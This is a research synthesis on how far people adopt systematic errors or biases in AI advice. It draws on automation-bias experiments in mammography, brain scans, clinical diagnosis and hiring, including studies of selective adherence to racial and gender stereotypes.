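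A second synthesis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. Only 67 of the 440 results, or 15%, measured behaviour, and 52 came from studies with real incentives. The first synthesis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, found people more favourable to AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour, while Zehnle and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction that could be due to chance.

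The human advisor's expertise also seems to matter. In the second synthesis, people preferred human experts to AI by 0.27 standard deviations but showed no preference between AI and non-experts. The human advice in Logg and colleagues' studies came mostly from ordinary participants, so their results do not show that people would favour a machine over a doctor or an experienced recruiter.

### Rating an advisor highly without following it

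People can rate one advisor much higher than another yet behave similarly after talking to either. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including those who served as advisors.

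Participants rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisors and its advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing. Yet average pledges were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The test was not very precise, and the published statistics imply that chatbot advice could have produced pledges anywhere from about £8 lower to £3 higher than human advice.

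This does not show that people gave the two advisors equal weight. When advisors named an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so even a large difference in weight would hardly have changed the donations. Also, only 64% of the people with a human advisor believed they had one, although the main results were the same when Maier and colleagues looked at those people alone.

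The chatbot's advice also differed from its own choice. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it mostly affirmed what users planned to do, in 87% of chats compared with 47% for human advisors. An auditor who tested only the model's own choice would therefore have wrongly expected it to push users hard towards giving. A transfer rate should use the recommendations that users actually receive, because a model's answers in isolation may be a poor substitute.

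### When aversion would limit a skew

Labeling an advisor as a machine or a human changes the weight of its advice by about as much as describing its quality does. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the gap between advisors described as good and those described as poor was 0.16. Calling a skewed system a machine, or concealing that it is one, would therefore change how much of its skew people adopt, but would not come close to removing it.

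Aversion could do more, but only if users recognise the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants the correct answer after every practice forecast. Someone who asks a chatbot what salary to request gets no such answer. She also sees only her own figure, so she cannot tell that the chatbot would have suggested a higher one to a man with the same qualifications. If the employer agrees to the lower amount, the advice will even seem right. Hiring raises a similar problem because, as Logg and colleagues note, an employer never sees what would have happened with a different choice.

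Even good feedback may make people averse to the wrong advisor. Suppose one system has no skew but makes normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 20, and another always runs 10 too high. The first misses by about 16 on average and the second by 10, so a user who compares the misses will drop the first and keep the second. That may be sensible for a single case, but over thousands of cases the first system's errors would largely cancel out, while the second's would all add up in the same direction.

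Aversion also reduces the weight people give to machine advice whether the advice is good or bad. If a user's weight fell from 0.45 to 0.30, a skew of 10 points would still move the estimate by 3 points, down from 4.5, and the user would lose a third of the benefit of whatever the advice got right. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves.

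## Why users fail to catch repeated machine errors

People can correct for a machine's systematic errors only if they notice them, which usually requires working out some answers themselves. Machine advice appeals to people largely because it saves them this work. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes a definition of automation bias by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that includes both acting on wrong advice (a commission error) and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error).

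Users who rely on a machine can make commission errors when it over-diagnoses a disease and omission errors when it under-diagnoses one. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) expect chatbots to cause both kinds of error in medicine. A doctor might start HIV drugs too early because a chatbot recommended it, or forget to ask about allergies because the chatbot didn't mention them.

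### How checking declines

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, people who had its help missed it more often than people who had only the instruments. Some also followed the computer's recommendations when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. Skitka, quoted by Schwartz and colleagues, concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

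In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that users miss machine errors because people with several tasks give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling well. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues note in *Check the box!* (2023) that automation bias tends to appear under heavy workloads and with systems that have run for a long time without an error.

A simple calculation shows why a good record reduces checking. Let p be the user's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss that catching it would prevent, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

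p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through wastes an hour. Checking saves time on average only if the machine's error rate is above 4 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or 1 in 12. A user who starts with no idea how good the machine is might estimate that rate by Laplace's rule of succession, (errors seen + 1) ÷ (answers checked + 2). After ten correct answers and no errors, the estimate is 1 in 12. After an eleventh, it falls to 1 in 13, and the user would expect checking to take more time than it saves.

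Few people do this calculation consciously, but anyone who behaves roughly this way stops learning about the machine's errors once they stop checking. Their estimate of p then stays low even if the next cases are of a kind that the machine always gets wrong.

The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses seems to affect how much they rely on it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which users who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. In Vicente and Matute's tissue task, people made more errors as the session went on. Kupfer and colleagues describe process-control experiments in which people who had seen the system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards.

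### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

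Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the machine's suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, averaging 4.0 on the paper's index of this tendency, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

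Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so these results give only an upper limit for the transfer rate. The rates would be 0.75, 0.69 and 0.45 if the radiologists would have been as accurate alone as with correct suggestions and every wrong answer was the one suggested. The correct suggestions probably helped, so the true rates are probably lower.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not apply directly to practice because the system was simulated. But 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, so the radiologists had many chances to become suspicious.

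In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

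The table shows the transfer rates from both experiments.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms, wrong category (upper limit) | Brain scans, false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Moderate | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Long | 0.45 | 0 |

The brain-scan results rest on only 30 ratings per group in each condition, and the change among moderately experienced readers could easily be due to chance. Still, more experience was associated with lower transfer in both experiments. One of the AI's false alarms was a harmless widening where a small artery branches off, which a reader who has seen many of these can dismiss quickly. In the formula, expertise therefore reduces the effort of a check and raises the chance that it reveals the error.

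### When the machine misses something

Experience seems to protect people less from omission errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions.

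The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases. Readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Because the AI marked none of them, its advice amounts to a detection rate of zero, so the transfer rate is (71 − 39) ÷ 71, or 0.45. This calculation uses medians because the abstract does not give averages.

In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something in a healthy breast, but the readers did not adopt its errors. They correctly cleared 21% of these cases without the AI and 39% with it.

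A false mark may be easier to resist than a missing one because it shows the reader where to look. When a mark is missing, the reader can catch the error only by searching the whole image as if the AI had not already searched it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers recommend that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms.

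However, the readers always used the AI in the second round, when they called back fewer patients in both sets of cases. Among healthy patients, the share called back fell 18 points, from 79% to 61%. If the readers had become more reluctant to call anyone back, that would explain part of the 32-point fall in detected cancers, and the true transfer rate would be lower than 0.45.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, about 6% fewer than the 0.47 without the AI, while the share of cancers they caught fell by almost half. Gaze rate is a crude measure of attention, but the result suggests that many readers looked at the images in much the same way and judged them differently. Kupfer and colleagues likewise describe earlier findings that some people check the necessary information and still follow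 the wrong advice.

Clinicians sometimes accept false alarms, even though experienced readers resisted false marks. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. The transfer rate was at most 0.25, and lower if clinicians would have made some of the same errors without the software.

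### A model that is wrong about one group of patients

Most of these experiments tested individual errors, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested a systematic one. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. They then judged whether each patient had one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

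Each clinician first judged two patients without AI. They then saw AI predictions for six more, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately skewed one. According to the trial registration, as reproduced by Syfrah, the skewed model had three versions. One always predicted a high likelihood of heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another did the same for pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each version's predictions for the other two diagnoses were normal.

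The clinicians' judgements were 73.0% accurate without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the skewed model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5).

The 11.3-point loss is an average over three diagnoses, and the model was skewed for only one, so accuracy on that one probably fell much more. If the whole loss came from that diagnosis, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points. With a starting accuracy of 73%, that drop gives a transfer rate of about 0.46 if the skewed predictions were always wrong, and a higher rate if some were right. This estimate is rough because the clinicians may not have started out equally accurate on all three diagnoses.

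The clinicians had little chance to discover the pattern because each saw only three patients with skewed predictions. Many also had no reason to look for one. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics.

About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map explaining the model's prediction whenever its score for a diagnosis was above 50 out of 100. The heat map highlighted the regions of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. The skewed model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the improvement −2.7 to 7.2).

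The heat maps contained evidence of the skew. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one from the model that over-diagnosed pneumonia in old patients. It highlights areas outside the lungs, where features such as low bone density indicate the patient's age. This patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. To catch the error, they would have had to realise that the highlighted areas were irrelevant to pneumonia and therefore distrust the score.

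AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which heat maps helped radiologists more than they helped Jabbour's hospital clinicians. When radiologists saw wrong AI advice before making their own assessment, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases, and heat-map explanations cut that rate roughly in half. The radiologists may have benefited more because they interpret images for a living.

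### Doctors trained to question AI

Knowing about AI's weaknesses does not reliably prevent these errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional sources, or both. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

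Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with the unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged set and 76.1% with the flawed one.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the other three, first-choice accuracy there fell by about 29 points, from 90.5% to 61.7%. That implies a transfer rate of about 0.32, or 0.40 using the trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Both rates are probably too high, because the comparison group had correct advice and would have done worse with none. The abstract also describes no common pattern among the inserted errors, so the trial is better evidence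 about single mistakes than about a consistent skew.

The physicians had about twelve minutes per case and could ignore the chatbot, so neither severe time pressure nor an obligation to use it explains why they accepted its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident language could make automation bias worse, though none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

### Effort, incentives and attitudes

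Kupfer and colleagues recorded how much people checked. Their 93 participants, nearly all students, acted as recruiters and used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The opening page showed the system's assessment of every applicant. The system overrated two applicants for each job who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". A real system with this last flaw would repeat the error for everyone with that title. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

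Participants who opened more of these pages chose more of the suitable applicants, with a correlation of 0.42 for the first job and 0.36 for the second. More capable participants may have explored more, so these correlations do not prove that the extra checking improved their choices.

The experiment also varied the instructions. Participants who read a warning that such systems make errors checked more, opening an average of 15.2 of the most detailed pages for the first job, compared with 8.3 in the control group. They did not choose significantly more suitable applicants, but they rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. All groups averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, so the task may have been too easy to show an improvement.

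Other participants read that they were legally responsible for the selection and would have to explain it. They did not check significantly more than the control group. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier flight-simulator research in which making people responsible for their overall performance did reduce automation bias. They suggest that everyone in an experiment may already expect to be evaluated, in which case the instruction would add little.

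Beck and colleagues tested the effects of effort and money in a much larger experiment, with 2,784 participants. Participants had to extract carbon dioxide emissions figures from tables in company reports. They saw a suggested figure, supposedly from an AI system, and decided whether it was right. Some only had to flag an error, while others also had to supply the correct figure.

People who had to supply the correction were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. In terms of the earlier calculation, having to correct an error reduces what a user gains by finding it. Similarly, in many workplaces a clerk who accepts a score can move on to the next file, but one who overrides it often has to write a justification.

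A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, although by the same calculation people should check more when a correct answer is worth more. The bonus may have been too small to matter, or people may respond more to immediate effort than to a later reward.

Attitudes predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. A week before the task, participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. The sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitudes cannot be randomly assigned, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways too.

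In this task, the correct figure was in the table, so sceptical users who checked it could reject the wrong suggestions and keep the right ones. Scepticism would be less useful where people can't check advice this way, as when judging an ambiguous X-ray, because it might only make them discount all advice, good and bad.

### Why a skew in hard cases is the least likely to be noticed

Suppose a machine advises on 200 cases with two possible answers each, and 20 of the cases are ambiguous. It is right about all 180 clear cases but wrong about ten of the ambiguous ones, always in the same direction. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it does no better than chance on the ambiguous cases, where people most need help. A user who checks one case in ten at random can expect to find one error.

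Even a user who examines an ambiguous case may not trust what they find. Suppose they are right 60% of the time in such cases, and their errors are independent of the machine's. When the two disagree, the user is in fact right 60% of the time. But a user who knows only the machine's overall record will compare two possibilities:

- the machine is wrong and the user is right: 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03
- the machine is right and the user is wrong: 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38

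On these figures, the chance that the user is right is 0.03 ÷ 0.41, or about 7%. Deferring is therefore reasonable, but it leaves the machine's error uncorrected. If the machine had made its mistakes in clear cases, where the user is right 99% of the time, that chance would be 84%, and the user would have good reason to overrule the machine.

Assuming that users and machines err independently overstates how many machine errors users will catch, because cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people as well. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers working without AI wrongly called back 79% of the healthy patients in whom the AI had marked something. A user who is inclined to make the same error as the machine sees no disagreement that would prompt a check.

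Some systematic errors also look like good judgement. Old age is a risk factor for pneumonia, and obesity is one for heart failure, so when Jabbour's models over-diagnosed pneumonia in older patients and heart failure in obese ones, each prediction was plausible. The error was in treating a risk factor as if it settled the diagnosis.

People often miss a skew even when they see cases side by side. In the hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, about 60% of the participants who received ethnically biased recommendations did not report noticing the bias when asked directly. As a group, participants with the biased algorithm still changed more of its scores than those with an unbiased one. Some people may therefore correct individual errors without recognising what the errors have in common.

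Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to if both reviewers see the same advice. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people who correct machine-suggested labels make more systematic errors than people who label from scratch, whose errors are more random. They also point out that studies often judge the quality of such work by how much reviewers agree, and reviewers who adopt the same wrong suggestion will agree. In one flight-simulator study that Kupfer and colleagues review, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

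## How users' own stereotypes affect which skews they adopt

People who don't check a recommendation may still compare it with what they already believe. A recruiter who associates management jobs with White men might accept a system's preference for them without checking it, but question a preference for anyone else.

Research on automation bias suggests that people will adopt a skew whichever group it favours, so the transfer rate should be the same in both directions. The selective adherence hypothesis is that people follow advice more readily when it agrees with their beliefs or stereotypes, which would make the rate higher for skews that match a stereotype. A more hopeful prediction is that people recognise unfair advice and correct it. The rate should then be lower for skews against a disadvantaged group, even when a stereotype supports them.

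Final decisions alone can't show which prediction is right, because users may be skewed before they see any advice. For example, a reviewer working alone might score men 2 points above equally good women, and might move 40% of the way towards any advisor. An advisor that puts men 10 points ahead would leave this reviewer with men 5.2 points ahead, while one that puts women 10 points ahead would leave the reviewer with women 2.8 points ahead. The reviewer would seem to have adopted 52% of the skew towards men and only 28% of the skew towards women, but the transfer rate is 0.4 in both cases.

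### Résumés with racially skewed recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested skews in both directions. In the study, 528 people in the United States screened résumés for well-paid, high-status jobs such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, or for low-status jobs such as housekeeper and usher. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). All were men, and their names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union, signalled their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, which tested participants' attention and helped disguise the study's purpose.

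Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to invite either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or one White candidate and two non-White candidates. Wilson and colleagues recorded which group got more of the invitations.

Each participant completed one scenario without advice, then three with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately skewed or severely skewed. The moderate skew either reproduced or reversed the average preference for White candidates that the researchers had found when three real language models ranked résumés. Severely skewed recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers excluded scenarios in which participants chose the unqualified candidate or an error had distorted the recommendations, leaving 1,526 scenarios.

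The table shows how often the advice and the participants favoured White candidates, with the transfer rates that follow.

| Job status and advice | Advice favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, no advice | – | 49.3% | – |
| High, moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 1.05 |
| High, moderately against | 26.3% | 25.0% | 1.06 |
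| High, severely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| High, severely against | 0% | 9.3% | 0.81 |
| Low, no advice | – | 41.4% | – |
| Low, moderately pro-White | 76.5% | 70.4% | 0.83 |
| Low, moderately against | 23.5% | 22.7% | 1.04 |
| Low, severely pro-White | 100% | 84.8% | 0.74 |
| Low, severely against | 0% | 13.8% | 0.67 |

In high-status jobs, participants adopted essentially all of a moderate skew and about four fifths of a severe one. As in the experiments on numerical advice, the larger skew moved people further even though they adopted a smaller fraction of it. The adoption rates slightly above 1 are probably due to chance, since participants' choices under moderate advice did not differ significantly from the recommendations.

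The direction of the skew made almost no difference. American stereotypes associate White people with high-status jobs, so selective adherence predicts a higher transfer rate for pro-White advice in those jobs, but the rates were the same. For severe skews in low-status jobs, the rate was slightly higher for pro-White advice, which goes against the stereotype. This difference reverses if the baseline is participants' choices with neutral advice instead of their choices without advice, with rates of 0.67 for pro-White advice and 0.74 for advice against White candidates.

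When asked directly, participants rated White people as considerably more competent than Black or Hispanic people, but only slightly more competent than Asian people. Neither these stated stereotypes nor a measure of unconscious associations nor hiring experience helped predict their choices.

Only the third interview place was really contested, so the change from 49.3% to 90.4% does not mean that White candidates took nearly all the interviews. Without advice, each qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview, regardless of race. Under severely pro-White advice, the chance rose to 95% for White candidates and fell to 55% for equally qualified candidates of other races, which is still a large disadvantage.

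The advice influenced even participants who thought little of it. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when severely skewed advice went against those candidates. Among participants who said the advice had been unimportant to their decisions, severely skewed advice changed choices by an average of only 4% when it matched racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. This is the opposite of selective adherence, and could mean that people find a familiar prejudice easier to recognise and resist. However, the analysis was exploratory, and participants judged the advice after they had made their choices.

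### Taking an implicit association test first

Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the other half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when two categories share a key. People who sort faster when high-status words share a key with White faces than with Black faces are thought to associate White people with status. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

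Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could lead participants to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype 13% more often. For high-status jobs, participants' preference was 13.0% higher for Black candidates and 12.7% higher for Hispanic candidates. In comparisons of White and Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% lower preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs.

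The evidence for this effect is weak. The overall interaction between job status and task order was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the pairwise comparisons was. The figures of about 13% therefore describe trends that could be due to chance.

The result also provides little evidence about how to reduce the transfer of a skew. Task order interacted with job status when all types of advice were combined, but the paper reports no significant interaction between task order and the advice itself. Someone who becomes more inclined to pick Black managers may still be swayed just as much by a skewed recommendation.

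### When the advice breaks a tie

The main limitation of the résumé experiment is that participants could follow the advice without choosing a clearly weaker candidate. The researchers had 40 people rate work histories without names, then used the four most similarly rated histories for each job. This made a racial preference easy to detect, but it also made almost any choice among the four defensible. Someone who can't decide between two candidates may follow a recommendation even if they trust it only slightly more than a coin toss.

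To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose a reviewer thinks the recommended candidate is q points better than the alternative, where q is negative if the reviewer prefers the alternative, and the recommendation adds 2 points. The reviewer will then choose the recommended candidate whenever q + 2 is above 0. Without the recommendation, the reviewer would choose that candidate only when q is above 0, which is half the time if q is spread evenly around 0.

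If candidates are nearly equal, with q between −2.5 and 2.5, the reviewer follows the advice 90% of the time, so the transfer rate is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. If candidates differ more, with q between −20 and 20, the reviewer values the recommendation just as much but follows it only 55% of the time, and the transfer rate is 0.1.

The rates of 0.7 to 1 therefore apply to close decisions. They do not measure how often a skewed system would lead a recruiter to reject a clearly better candidate, because the simulated AI never recommended the unqualified one. But close decisions are common when a firm has many suitable applicants for a few places, and a skew in those decisions can exclude many people from one group.

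### Professionals choosing between unequal applicants

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Recruiters earned more if they picked someone who was good at sums, and bankers earned more if they picked someone who repaid generously.

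The professionals saw each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. About a third received no AI advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the people using it that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

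The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If they would otherwise have chosen each applicant half the time, the transfer rate was about 0.1. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation.

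Even this weak influence changed which gender the professionals favoured. Working alone, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they favoured men when they used the generic one. They also favoured Germans, and the fair model did not remove that preference. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

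Before making any choices, the professionals stated which types of applicant they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues found that these preferences did not influence choices more when people had AI advice. For example, people who said they preferred men chose men more often than others did, but the difference was about the same with the fair model, the generic model and no model.

This suggests that a user's preferences and an advisor's skew simply add together. In the model above, a preference for men would add a constant to q for every male applicant, whatever the advice. The paper concludes that professionals followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. Adding the two influences would also produce that pattern, although the conclusion sounds more like selective adherence. A recruiter who already prefers men will agree more often with a system that recommends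 them, even if the system influences that recruiter no more than it influences anyone else.

The résumé experiment and this one differ in too many ways to say why the transfer rates were so far apart. The professionals had relevant experience and money at stake, and they were judging unequal applicants. They also stated their preferences first, which may have made them more attached to their own judgement. The warning about discrimination can't be the whole explanation, because people followed the fair model no more closely than the biased one.

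### Evidence for selective adherence

The term "selective adherence" comes from the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. In their experiments, participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

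The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's review, participants followed the negative prediction more often when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The pattern was similar for algorithmic and human advice, so the effect did not depend on a machine's apparent objectivity.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, the effect of a stereotype may depend on how recently people have been reminded of the harm it can do.

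Some participants might also have judged the minority teacher more harshly without any advice, and their choices would still count as adherence to the prediction. The experiments are therefore good evidence that negative advice is more likely to end in a negative decision when it concerns a stereotyped person, but weaker evidence that the advice itself has more influence.

### Advice that reinforces or reverses a stereotype

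Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, measured how much people stereotyped before giving them advice. In four experiments, 782 participants looked at photographs of young White men and women and picked the character traits that best fitted their first impression of each face. Other people had already rated how strongly each trait was associated with men or women, so the researchers could measure stereotyping as the difference in these ratings between the traits a participant chose for men and those they chose for women.

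Participants judged 24 faces on their own, then another 24 with advice they believed came from an AI system. For some participants, the advice always reinforced gender stereotypes by recommending typically male traits for men and typically female traits for women. For others, it always challenged them by doing the reverse. In two experiments the advice consisted of highlighted traits. In the other two, the language model GPT-3.5 turned such traits into a short description of each person.

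Every group stereotyped men and women to some extent before the advice. Advice that matched the stereotypes strengthened them, and advice that contradicted them reversed them, so that participants ended up giving women more typically male traits than they gave men. People therefore adopt skews that contradict their stereotypes as well as skews that match them.

But participants seemed to adopt more of a skew when it matched their stereotypes. The paper reports that their final skew was a larger share of the advice's skew with reinforcing advice in all four experiments. The difference was statistically significant in the two experiments with highlighted traits but not in the two with written descriptions.

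These shares do not subtract participants' own stereotyping, so they have the same problem as the example of the reviewer who starts 2 points in favour of men. Let t be the transfer rate, and let b be participants' skew without advice as a fraction of the advisor's skew. If t is the same in both directions, then

- share with reinforcing advice = t + (1 − t) × b
- share with challenging advice = t − (1 − t) × b

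The average of the two shares is t, and the gap between them is 2 × (1 − t) × b. The table lists the reported shares, the single transfer rate that could explain both, and the value of b that rate would require.

| Form of advice | Share, reinforcing | Share, challenging | Single transfer rate | Required b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted traits | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Highlighted traits, repeat | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
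| Description, seed traits mostly verbatim | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Description, freer wording | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Participants' own stereotyping would explain the whole gap, without any selective adherence, if it was only 6% to 14% as strong as the advisor's. It must explain at least part of the gap, because participants did stereotype without advice. The experiments therefore show clearly that people can adopt a skew in either direction, but not that they resist one direction more.

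Participants agreed less often with advice that challenged stereotypes about men than with advice that reinforced them, but agreed about equally often with both kinds of advice about women. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of campaigning have weakened stereotypes about women more than those about men. Some of the difference could also come from participants' starting preferences, which agreement rates do not adjust for.

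GPT-3.5's descriptions seemed to make challenging advice more persuasive. Participants' final skew was 45% of the advisor's in the third experiment, compared with 29% in the second, where the advisor only highlighted traits. The descriptions did not make reinforcing advice detectably more persuasive. These comparisons are between separate experiments, and participants also chose three traits per face instead of two, so the descriptions may not be the only cause of the difference.

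People had little reason to reject either kind of advice in this task, because they couldn't check from a photograph whether a stranger was ambitious or caring, and a wrong answer had no consequences. As when choosing between equally qualified job candidates, they could follow the advice without giving up an answer they knew to be better.

### Correcting a penalty against Turkish applicants

The German hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people do correct some skews. Its 260 participants, most of whom had no experience in human resources, assessed eight applicants for a management job and eight for a software job. An algorithm gave each applicant a score from 0 to 100%, which participants could change with a slider. Each applicant had an equally qualified counterpart. For half the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants 10% lower than their German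 counterparts. For the other half, it gave equally qualified applicants almost identical scores.

The published corrections allow an estimate of how much of the penalty remained after participants adjusted the scores. In one pair of management applicants, participants who saw the skewed scores lowered the German applicant's score by an average of 6.42 points and raised the Turkish applicant's by 4.72, moving the gap by 11.14 points in the Turkish applicant's favour. Participants who saw fair scores also moved it in that direction, by 4.50 points, so the skew prompted an extra correction of 6.64 points. If the penalty was 10 points, 3.36 points of it remained, or about 34%.

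The same calculation gives 0.54, 0.65 and 0.80 for the other three comparisons, and the average across all four is about 0.58. These figures differ from the usual transfer rate because the baseline is a fair algorithm instead of no algorithm. Participants also started from the algorithm's scores, so anyone who left a slider alone adopted the score in full. Even so, participants as a group removed about two fifths of the penalty.

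Equal qualifications may have helped these participants resist the skew, although they made it harder to resist in the résumé experiment. A recruiter who must reject one of four equally good candidates can defend any choice. But two equally qualified applicants should get the same score, so a 10-point gap between them looks like an error even to someone who has not noticed the wider pattern.

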